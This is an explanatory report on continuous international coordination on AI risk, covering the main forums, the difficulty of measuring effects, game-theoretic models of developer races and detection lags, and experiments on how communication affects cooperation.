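# Continuous International Coordination on AI Risk: What It Looks Like and Whether It Works

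## What continuous coordination means and what it is meant to prevent

Continuous international coordination on AI risk is regular communication and joint work across borders, meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It involves states, developers and professional bodies. States send officials to summits, run institutes that test AI models and negotiate with rival governments. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge and decide when to release a model. The most important here are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Professional bodies, such as the engineers' association IEEE and the committees that write international technical standards, supply common methods and let specialists from rival countries work on the same document.

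*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, describes coordination as a continuing part of safety work, because evaluation, monitoring, incident response and recovery all draw on it. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, uses a similar idea in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), where "coordinated governance" means cooperation on evaluation, verification, incident response and capacity building, with clear divisions of responsibility. Continuous coordination differs from a binding treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, which creates legal duties between the states that ratify it. It also differs from national or regional regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies within one jurisdiction, and from a one-off declaration, which records what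 the signatories could agree on at one date and does not oblige them to meet again.

Such coordination mostly produces voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The case for starting with these is largely practical. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and expected early progress to come from non-binding agreements. Coordination also doesn't require every country to adopt the same law, as Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* noted in 2021, when most national AI policies were still new.

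Diplomats have long called much of this confidence-building. A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that makes a rival's behaviour easier to read without limiting what the rival can do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI after a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper lists three advantages over treaties: the measures involve fewer parties, are easier to negotiate, and can become more specific as the technology changes. Because they are flexible, governments can also discard them more easily, as the paper notes.

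### Misuse and races

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, a cyberattack or weapons development. In an everyday case, a father answers the phone and hears his daughter's voice asking for money after an accident. A fraudster has cloned her voice from a short video, using a model built in one country and servers in another. The father is in a third country, whose police cannot reach the fraudster. If a developer notices the fraud and closes the fraudster's account, he can still open one with a competitor unless the developer warns it.

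A race here means competition in which each developer or state cuts safety effort because it fears that a rival will get ahead. For example, two companies may be preparing similar AI assistants. Testers at the first company ask for another month to examine a fault, but the rival announces a launch for next week, so the first company ships its product with the fault. Both companies might have preferred that both wait. Game theorists have formalised this kind of situation. Governments reason in much the same way. Donald Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026).

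No single country or company can solve either problem alone. A national law applies only within that country's borders, which models, servers and criminals can cross, and a country that tightens its rules may lose developers to a neighbour. A company that slows down bears all the lost business and product delays itself, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the safety benefit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes this as a public-good problem and adds that nobody has authority over all the actors that must coordinate their responses in an emergency: developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and governments.

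Specialists rate the race problem about as highly as any other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and may revise their answers after reading the group's answers and reasons. Competitive dynamics are listed second among 24 risks, but are tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at a mean severity of 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

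When experts assumed that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to grave misuse, fell from 21% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that races respond well to policy, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and because they described the mitigations so loosely that experts may have imagined different ones. They also did not ask which measures work. Some panel members had nominated themselves, and each rated severity only in fields where they claimed expertise, which may have pushed the figures up. The study is good evidence that informed people take races seriously, but it does not estimate what international talks would achieve.

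### Four ways in which regular contact could help

Sharing warnings is the simplest form of continuous coordination. One developer or government discovers a criminal technique, a flaw or a near miss, and tells others before they encounter it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and reports that organisations now learn lessons in isolation and share them inconsistently, if at all. Other dangerous industries have reporting deadlines. In the United States, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recounts, laboratories must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours after an organism escapes containment. Nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and keep reporting as events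 unfold. These are national legal duties, but they suggest what to measure internationally. If warnings work, the time between one party's discovery and another's protective step shrinks, and a technique that succeeded against one developer fails against the next. An increase in reports would not be enough to show this, because the recipients might not act on them.

Agreeing on terms and tests lets people in different countries know that they are talking about the same danger. The usual model is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which gives officials everywhere the same terms for an accident's severity. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes similar shared risk categories for AI. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the first joint guidance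 from a network of government testing institutes, covering how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. Signs of success would be two institutes testing the same model and getting results that a third party can compare, and a regulator or developer acting on a foreign result without repeating the work. Mengesha gives a reason to expect slower progress than in the nuclear field, because AI harms often lack clear boundaries, as when psychological damage builds up gradually among vulnerable users.

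Making intentions believable is harder, because a party that plans to race has every reason to say that it will not. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. A costly signal is more believable because it is an act or statement that would hurt an insincere party, such as a developer admitting outside inspectors or delaying a profitable release. Verification goes further by checking a promise without relying on the promiser's word. Its value depends partly on the detection lag, the time between a breach and when others discover it, since a long lag lets a cheat pull far ahead. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and agencies file dated "if-then" plans for specified emergencies, with bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act. States may resist such openness about their capabilities.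 Shoker and colleagues see a partial way around this, because safety research and performance research are separate enough that rivals can share one while protecting the other. The change in conduct to look for is one party keeping a costly safeguard while a rival is gaining, or opening its work to inspection, and the rival then doing the same.

Crisis communication is meant to reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel, through which one government would warn the other of a serious AI incident, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) from one country entering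 the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The same article reports doubts about whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. The channel could be judged by whether both sides answer promptly in drills and whether, in a real emergency, a government holds back retaliation until it has heard an explanation, but not by how long it goes unused.

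### The main forums

The table lists the places where most of this contact happens. Its figures for the G7, OECD and ISO/IEC date from February 2025 and come from *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). The United Nations row draws on *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), and the summits row draws on *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (Voice&Data, 2026). "Evaluation network" is short for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was named the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

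| Forum | Who takes part | How often it meets | Do the results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies, scientists, UN officials | About once a year | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 and 49 supporting governments; developers report to it | Follows the yearly G7 cycle | No; voluntary code of conduct |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | 44 governments and their experts | Standing body | No; recommendations |
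| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | UN member states; 40 researchers on the panel | Yearly, from July 2026 | No |
| Evaluation network | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Periodically; in Seoul in July 2026 | No; shared guidance |
| US–China AI Dialogue | The two governments | Exchange planned for November 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) | Members from 59 countries | Standing committee | Only if a law or contract adopts the standard |
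| IEEE | Engineers, companies, academics | Standing working groups | Only if a law or contract adopts the standard |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | Standing industry body | No |

Leaders' meetings can add to the official timetable. Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by 19 November, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Diplomats also distinguish meetings by the participants' authority. Track 1 is official dialogue between governments. Track 2 is unofficial dialogue between experts who cannot commit their governments, and Track 1.5 mixes the two.

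Analysts disagree about whether having so many overlapping bodies helps. Kerry and colleagues favour it, arguing that a network survives the failure of any one part and lets willing countries move first. The Carnegie Endowment also expects many institutions, but warns of gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a government dissatisfied with one body turns to another or founds its own. Overlap also makes results harder to judge. When a developer starts publishing safety tests after several forums have asked for them, it is hard to tell which request, if any, prompted the change.

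### Why the effects are hard to measure

If no AI-assisted attack cripples a power grid in the next five years, the forums may have helped to prevent one, or such an attack may have been harder than people feared. We can't check directly which is true, because we can't observe the same five years without the talks.

Misuse is also hidden because fraudsters conceal their methods, victims often stay silent, and most governments are not set up to collect what companies know. The World Internet Conference assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Better reporting would by itself raise the number of known incidents, so a rising total could mean that coordination is failing or that it has begun to work.

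Parties that join an agreement may already differ from those that don't. A developer that would have tested its models carefully anyway gives up little by pledging to do so, while one that intends to cut corners has reason to stay away. Comparing members with outsiders may therefore mix the effect of membership with these existing differences. Politics also affects who joins. Kerry and colleagues note that China joined the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, but not the one that followed in Seoul. It helps to compare the same party before and after it joins, and to give more weight to actions that require it to give something up, though other pressures may have changed over the same months.

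Mengesha argues that where no institution can enforce promises, people should judge coordination by whether it measurably improves on the status quo rather than demand guarantees. That standard is fair, but it requires a measure of the status quo, and nobody has a reliable one, especially for misuse.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Mathematical models can show under what conditions talking would change a rational competitor's choice, but not whether real competitors meet those conditions. Experiments supply the missing comparison group, since researchers can let some participants talk and forbid others to, though volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from ministers or chief executives. The history of nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies offers real stakes and decades of follow-up, but there are few cases, and each differs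 in its politics and technology. Minutes, declarations and joint tests show what a forum produced, but a forum can produce a great deal without changing how companies build or release models. Audits of promises give more direct evidence about behaviour because they compare what a company said with what it did, although even a kept promise may describe something the company was going to do anyway.

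## What mathematical models of races say about talking

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest models of a race, two developers each choose care (full safety testing) or haste. A developer's payoff is a number for how well things turn out for it, counting both profit and danger. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two such games. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

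| Game | Own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Care | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Haste | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Care | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Haste | 2 | 1 |

### Promises before a single choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets more by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both developers therefore rush and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by being careful. Cheap talk, such as promising each other beforehand to be careful, should not change this, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gets more by rushing and knows that the rival reasons the same way.

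The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The payoffs are the same as in the first game, except that rushing past a careful rival now brings 2 instead of 5. Each developer now does best by matching its rival, so both could settle on care or both on haste. A developer would rush only if it doubted that its rival would be careful. If the rival will be careful with probability p, care brings 3p on average and haste brings 2p + (1 − p), so care is the better choice when p exceeds one half. A conversation that raised p from 40% to 60% would change the outcome without any penalty for rushing.

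Danger can turn the first game into the second. If a lone rush had a 60% chance of ending in a disaster that destroyed the whole prize, its average payoff would fall from 5 to 2. Similarly, in the model of competing firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the same logic between countries. A country that holds back alone is exposed to an advancing rival, and because the rival has the same fear, a mutual agreement is worth having. Talks about how dangerous a technology is may therefore achieve more than promises of good behaviour, because evidence of danger can change what each side wants to do.

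The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a promise may carry no information even in a stag hunt. A developer that has already decided to rush gets 2 if its rival is careful and only 1 if the rival rushes too, so it benefits from promising care if that makes the rival careful. A sincere developer makes the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. The usual reply is that a developer that expects to be believed has no reason to break its promise, because care is the best response to care. The disagreement is about whether the developer decides what to do before or after it speaks. The objection is serious for AI because a developer that rushes will nearly always gain from a slower competitor. How far real people believe such promises is a question for experiments.

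Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, takes a similar view of company statements. She argues that declarations of ethical commitment can work as signals only if they reliably accompany ethical conduct. She also asks how easily a developer could fake a given signal, and warns that expensive signals might be incompatible with competitive success.

In the stag hunt, a developer could show that it intends to be careful by spending 1.5 on a visible safety measure before choosing. If it and its rival then both took care, it would end with 1.5, more than the 1 it would get if both rushed. If it rushed, it would end with 0.5 at best, less than it could get by rushing without spending the money, so only a developer that intends to be careful has reason to spend it. No such spending works in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that plans to rush gains 4 when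 its rival trusts it, while a sincere one gains only 2. The one that plans to rush would always be willing to spend more to win that trust. In that game, the penalty has to fall on whoever breaks the promise, through a bond they would forfeit or inspectors who would notice missing tests.

### Repeated contact and the detection lag

Most rivals compete more than once. A developer that rushes this year can expect others to rush next year, and that threat can sustain care even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the model, T is the payoff for rushing past a careful rival (5 in the table), R is the payoff for mutual care (3) and P is the payoff for mutual haste (1). The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives today to a payoff one period later. It is low for a party that is impatient or doubts that the contest will continue. Everyone is careful until they discover a breach and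 hasty ever after. They discover a breach k periods after it happens.

Permanent care is worth R/(1 − δ). A breach brings T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Care pays at least as well as a breach if R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. δ must therefore be at least 0.50 if rivals discover a breach after one period, 0.84 if they take four periods, and 0.94 if they take twelve. Parties with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain care with a lag of six periods but not seven.

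This is the formal case for continuous contact, and it holds only if contact shortens the detection time, k. Visiting testers or shared incident records might do that, but an annual exchange of statements does not change k. Contact is also useful because mutual haste remains an equilibrium (a pattern that no party gains by abandoning on its own), however patient the parties are. They still have to agree to be careful and agree on what counts as a breach, and talk can solve this kind of problem in a stag hunt.

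The formula also assumes that nobody mistakes an innocent act for a breach, but detection is less reliable in practice. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that monitor one another imperfectly end up in a war of attrition, in which each carries on, hoping the others will give up first.

A decisive final prize weakens the argument further. Suppose a breach brings 20 instead of 5 because it secures a lasting lead. The right-hand side rises to 17/19, so δ must reach 0.89 with a lag of one period and 0.97 with a lag of four. If the cheat wins the race before anyone notices, there is no later period to retaliate in, so no amount of patience is enough.

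*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with simulated developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Safe developers pay a cost at every step. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but they risk losing everything in a disaster. Developers with a conditional strategy start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Each step yields market income of 4, and the winner takes a prize of 10,000.

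When the race lasted a million steps, the prize hardly mattered, and the safe and conditional strategies took over. When it lasted 100 steps, the prize was worth 100 per step, far more than the market income. In the shorter race, everyone would have been better off if all had played safe when the risk of disaster was above 33%, but safe strategies prevailed only when it was above 78%. Adding the conditional strategy did not change these thresholds.

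Ignoring the small market income, the payoffs also imply a boundary inside that range, at a risk of about 67%. A lone rusher takes the whole prize at 1.5 times the pace, while two safe developers split it, so rushing past a safe rival is the better choice as long as (1 − risk) × 1.5 exceeds 0.5. Below 67% the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78% they face a stag hunt, in which they rush only if they doubt that the other will be safe, so only there could a believable promise change what they do. The percentages depend on the chosen speed advantage and are not estimates of real danger.

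Writers disagree about whether AI has such a finishing line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some who think that the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. What governments believe about this affects repeated contact as much as whether it is true, because a government convinced that the next two years will settle everything has little reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

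### What rivals learn about each other

Forums also spread facts about what each party can build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that such openness can intensify a race. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

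The winning team's safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the system fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a losing team as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap divided by the enmity, or 0.3, because a higher level would let the other team overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 plus the enmity, or 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because cutting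 corners would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the added risk.

Openness can also help. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.6, a leader that sees the gap can afford complete safety and still win, whereas one that knew only its own capability would have accepted a 5% risk. But close races weigh more heavily in the average:

| Average risk of disaster, two teams, µ = 2 | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
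|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Private knowledge is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous whenever they are close in skill. Public knowledge isn't always riskier, though. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, so that taking risks counts for more than skill, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

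Developers that measure their own AI models are no longer in the safest case, where no team knows any team's capabilities, so the remaining choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or share it. This choice doesn't cover all information, since a warning about a new fraud technique reveals little about the sender's place in the race, and nothing in the race model counts against sharing it. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, and acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. One meeting might therefore both raise the risk by revealing capabilities and lower it by reducing enmity. In the example with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, making them public raises the risk from 30% to 70%, and enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.43 to return the risk to 30%.

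Firms can lower enmity by pledging to share the winnings. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the same model by having every firm promise to give away part of any enormous profit. If firms pledge half, and regard its going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. The leader in the example then raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. Firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn one another's capabilities, which makes the pledge more credible. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge a larger worry, that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

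Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by adding a quantity m, called decisiveness, which measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. When m is 1, a performance lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning; when m is 6, it gives 86%. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. A leader with a close rival cuts corners when every small gain in performance counts, but has much less reason to when luck may decide the winner.

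This narrows the earlier warning without removing it. It also gives some reason to start exchanging information early, while progress is still uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Nikita Khrushchev's unsupported boasts about Soviet missile production in 1957. American officials, who could not see the real numbers, feared they were behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model well, but the researchers chose it after building the model, so it does not test the model.

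In another version of the model, either the winner or the loser can cause the disaster, which may be closer to AI, where more than one developer tests dangerous systems. Each then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution while relying partly on the other's caution for safety. If the two contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, the safety level in the no-information case falls to 55% of its former value.

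Sharing safety knowledge can carry risks, though it looks less risky than sharing news of capabilities. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that slowly learn about a dangerous technology. In each period they can wait, use a weaker version they understand better, or use the strongest version they can build. In the model, safer technology has a direct benefit, but it also tempts states to use versions they would otherwise have left alone, an effect known as risk compensation.

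In the paper's low-enmity example, the lagging state stays out of the race while the strongest version carries a disaster risk between about 17% and 20%. Once that risk drops below 17%, the lagging state joins in at full strength, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. The paper models safety improvements that reach both sides, but not the act of sharing them. Shared safety research would be one way to produce such improvements.

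Past a certain level of safety, every further improvement reduces the total risk, and bitter rivals reach that level sooner. Stafford and colleagues reason that bitter rivals already use risky versions, so making the technology safer draws in fewer new users. A small safety improvement is therefore most likely to backfire between states on fairly good terms. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable laggard facing a bitter rival cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that human volunteers may do something similar.

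### Pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, return to the simulated race with a prize of 10,000 after 100 steps and let developers make a pledge first. Two developers may agree to act safely at every step, and the pledge takes effect only if both accept. The population contains five strategies:

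- developers that pledge and keep their word, but never punish anyone;
- developers that refuse to pledge and act safely anyway;
- developers that pledge and then act unsafely;
- developers that refuse to pledge and openly act unsafely;
- developers that pledge, keep their word and punish a partner that does not.

Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its pledge, and developers that never pledged are not punished. In one version the betrayed partner imposes the punishment and loses some speed itself, and in the other an outside institution imposes it. Han and colleagues prefer punishing only broken pledges to penalising all risk-taking, because in parts of their model the danger is low and fast development benefits everyone. They report that pledges backed by sanctions produce more safety in the dilemma range than punishment alone, without discouraging harmless speed elsewhere.

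The sanctions make the pledges effective. Without them, a developer that pledges and then acts unsafely moves at speed 1.5 against an honest partner's 1 and wins the prize unless a disaster occurs. In one of the settings that Han and colleagues simulate, punishment slows the offender by 1 unit and the punisher by 0.3. The offender's speed then drops to 0.5 and the honest developer's to 0.7, which puts the honest developer ahead. If punishing slows the punisher by a full unit too, the punisher stops while the offender keeps moving, so the threat is much weaker.

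Two features limit what this result can show about AI forums. The abstract describes the pledges as "binding agreements", but the voluntary commitments made at forums are not binding. The sanction also comes one round after an unsafe act, which amounts to a detection lag of one step in a race of a hundred. A forum that collected promises but could neither spot a breach quickly nor slow the offender would lack the model's main mechanism. How well the companies have kept real pledges is a separate, empirical question.

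### When the models favour talk

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out conditions for cooperation that correspond closely to the parts of a two-player game. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another more, gain more if they are all careful, lose less by being careful when others are not, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more if they all rush.

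Of these conditions, talk affects trust most directly, but the others determine how much trust is needed. In the stag hunt above, a developer needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will be careful before it will be careful too. If customers or a government covered part of the loss from being careful alone, raising that payoff from 0 to 0.5, the developer would need to be only one-third sure.

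OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the paper, lists four strategies for the industry: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, greater transparency, and incentives for standards. The models support some of these more firmly than others. Communicating risks can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Transparency about safety practices can shorten the detection lag, but transparency about capabilities can make a close and decisive race worse. Collaboration helps if it lowers enmity, though Stafford and colleagues found a complication for small safety improvements.

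Talk is therefore most likely to work when racing ahead alone looks dangerous even to the party that would win, when others would discover a breach long before it gave any advantage, and when no single prize ends the race. Where those conditions fail, talk works in the models only if there is a penalty for breaking an agreement.

These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The two-player games and the information models treat a state or company as a single calculating actor with known payoffs. Real capabilities are rarely fully public or fully private, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Some results also depend on numbers the modellers had to choose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, lets governments choose only between a complete pause and a race with an assumed 15% risk of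 catastrophe.

In these models, safety also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran the race model of Han and colleagues on networks where a few players have far more connections than the rest. Unsafe development was much rarer than when everyone competed with everyone. A grid where each player met only its neighbours made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that influencing a well-chosen minority could shift a whole population, which would favour small forums of central players over large ones. However, their simulations used between 100 and 1,024 players, far more than the number of frontier developers.

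The models' most important assumption may be that safety work always slows a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit, and in Han and colleagues' model, safety costs money and reduces speed. If some safety work also made products more reliable and easier to sell, developers would do that part without any agreement, and talks could focus on the precautions that would make a company lose its lead.

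## What experiments and simulation exercises show

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether talking helps people cooperate. They use social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma but often with more than two players. They let only some groups talk before choosing, and usually pay players according to the result. The talk binds nobody, so it should change nothing if players care only about their own earnings.

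In practice, communication makes a large difference to cooperation. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and showed that pure self-interest usually predicts people's choices poorly. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's summary of his figures in *A Behavioral Approach to the Rational Choice Theory of Collective Action* (1998), face-to-face talk raised the rate of cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in games played once, and by about 40 points in repeated games where players could talk before each round.

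Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 results and found that communication increased cooperation, with an average effect of d = 1.01. Here d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average player who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and the written figure puts the average player above about 68% of those who could not communicate. Governments and companies do much of their business between meetings in writing, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to that part of their contact.

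The form of written communication also seems to matter. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (2006), Bochet, Page and Putterman let some groups talk in an anonymous chat room and others exchange only numbers showing what they might contribute. The chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, while the numbers had no overall effect. People can argue, explain and object in free discussion, but not when they only exchange stated intentions.

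Research on why talking increases cooperation is inconclusive, according to a review by Rose Meleady and her co-authors. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tried to separate three explanations: talk may make strangers feel closer, let them judge each other's character, or let them make promises that they dislike breaking. Face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the paper attributes about 74% of this increase to players recognising whether their partner was the cooperative type. That effect would carry over badly to diplomacy, because even if a negotiator correctly judges that her counterpart is honest, somebody else may decide what the counterpart's government does.

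Experiments also bear on Aumann's objection that a player in a stag hunt will promise to be careful whatever he intends. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Charness found that pairs usually reached the better outcome when the sender wrote his message before choosing his own move, and did so much less often when he wrote it afterwards. Clark, Kay and Sefton found in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) that talk helped less in games where the sender had a reason to want trust whatever he planned to do. If Charness's result applies to companies, a meeting held before they fix their release plans is more likely to help than one held afterwards.

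### One conversation or many

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) directly compared single and repeated discussions. They wanted to know whether people sharing a resource, such as a fishery or a grazing range, can keep commitments to one another without an outside enforcer.

Eight players each received tokens every round and divided them between a market with a fixed return and a shared resource. The resource paid well when the group used it lightly and badly when the group overused it. Players first played several rounds without talking. In one treatment they then held a single discussion, and in another they could talk before every round. They always made their choices in private and saw the group's total after each round, so they could tell at once that someone had broken an agreement, but not who. In the treatments with sanctions, players could see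 individual choices and pay a fee to fine someone.

The table gives approximate yields for the version with 25 tokens per player. Yield is the extra profit the group drew from the resource, as a share of the most it could have drawn.

| Treatment | Yield | Yield after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | – |
| Sanctions without talk | 37% | 9% |
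| One discussion, after which the group adopted sanctions | 93% | 90% |

A single conversation more than doubled the yield, and repeated conversations added another 18 points. Continued discussion let players complain about a breach and renew the agreement before it collapsed. Sanctions without discussion produced the lowest yield after subtracting fines and fees, since players punished one another without having agreed on what deserved punishment.

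The result for repeated talk is less certain than it looks in the table. Each treatment had only a handful of groups, so one quarrelsome group could noticeably shift an average. Balliet, drawing on a larger body of evidence, found no statistically significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it. That doesn't prove the two are equal, and the experiments he compared differed in many other ways, which could hide a real advantage for talk during the game. It is reasonable to expect continuing contact to do better than a single meeting, but this advantage is much less certain than the advantage of some talk over none.

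The figure for combined talk and sanctions also needs care, because the groups in the last row had chosen to adopt sanctions, and groups that can agree on penalties may be more cooperative to begin with. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later experiment with a shared resource in which punishment by other players raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not players could also make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. These experimental results are almost the reverse of those from the race models, in which penalties were decisive and promises played a minor part.

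### Pledges against an uncertain disaster

The harm people fear from AI may arrive all at once, after developers cross some line, rather than growing a little with each extra boat as it does in a fishery. Climate researchers have built games with this kind of threshold.

In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave each member of a six-person group €40. Over ten rounds, the group had to pay €120 into a common account. If it fell short, everyone faced a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. In some treatments, players twice made nonbinding announcements of how much they planned to contribute. In others, the rules put half the players at a disadvantage by making them pay more in the first three rounds.

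| Groups that reached the target, out of ten | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 | 7 |
| Unequal players | 2 | 6 |

Pledges seem to have helped most where players started from unequal positions and had to work out who should make up the difference. Each condition had only ten groups, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

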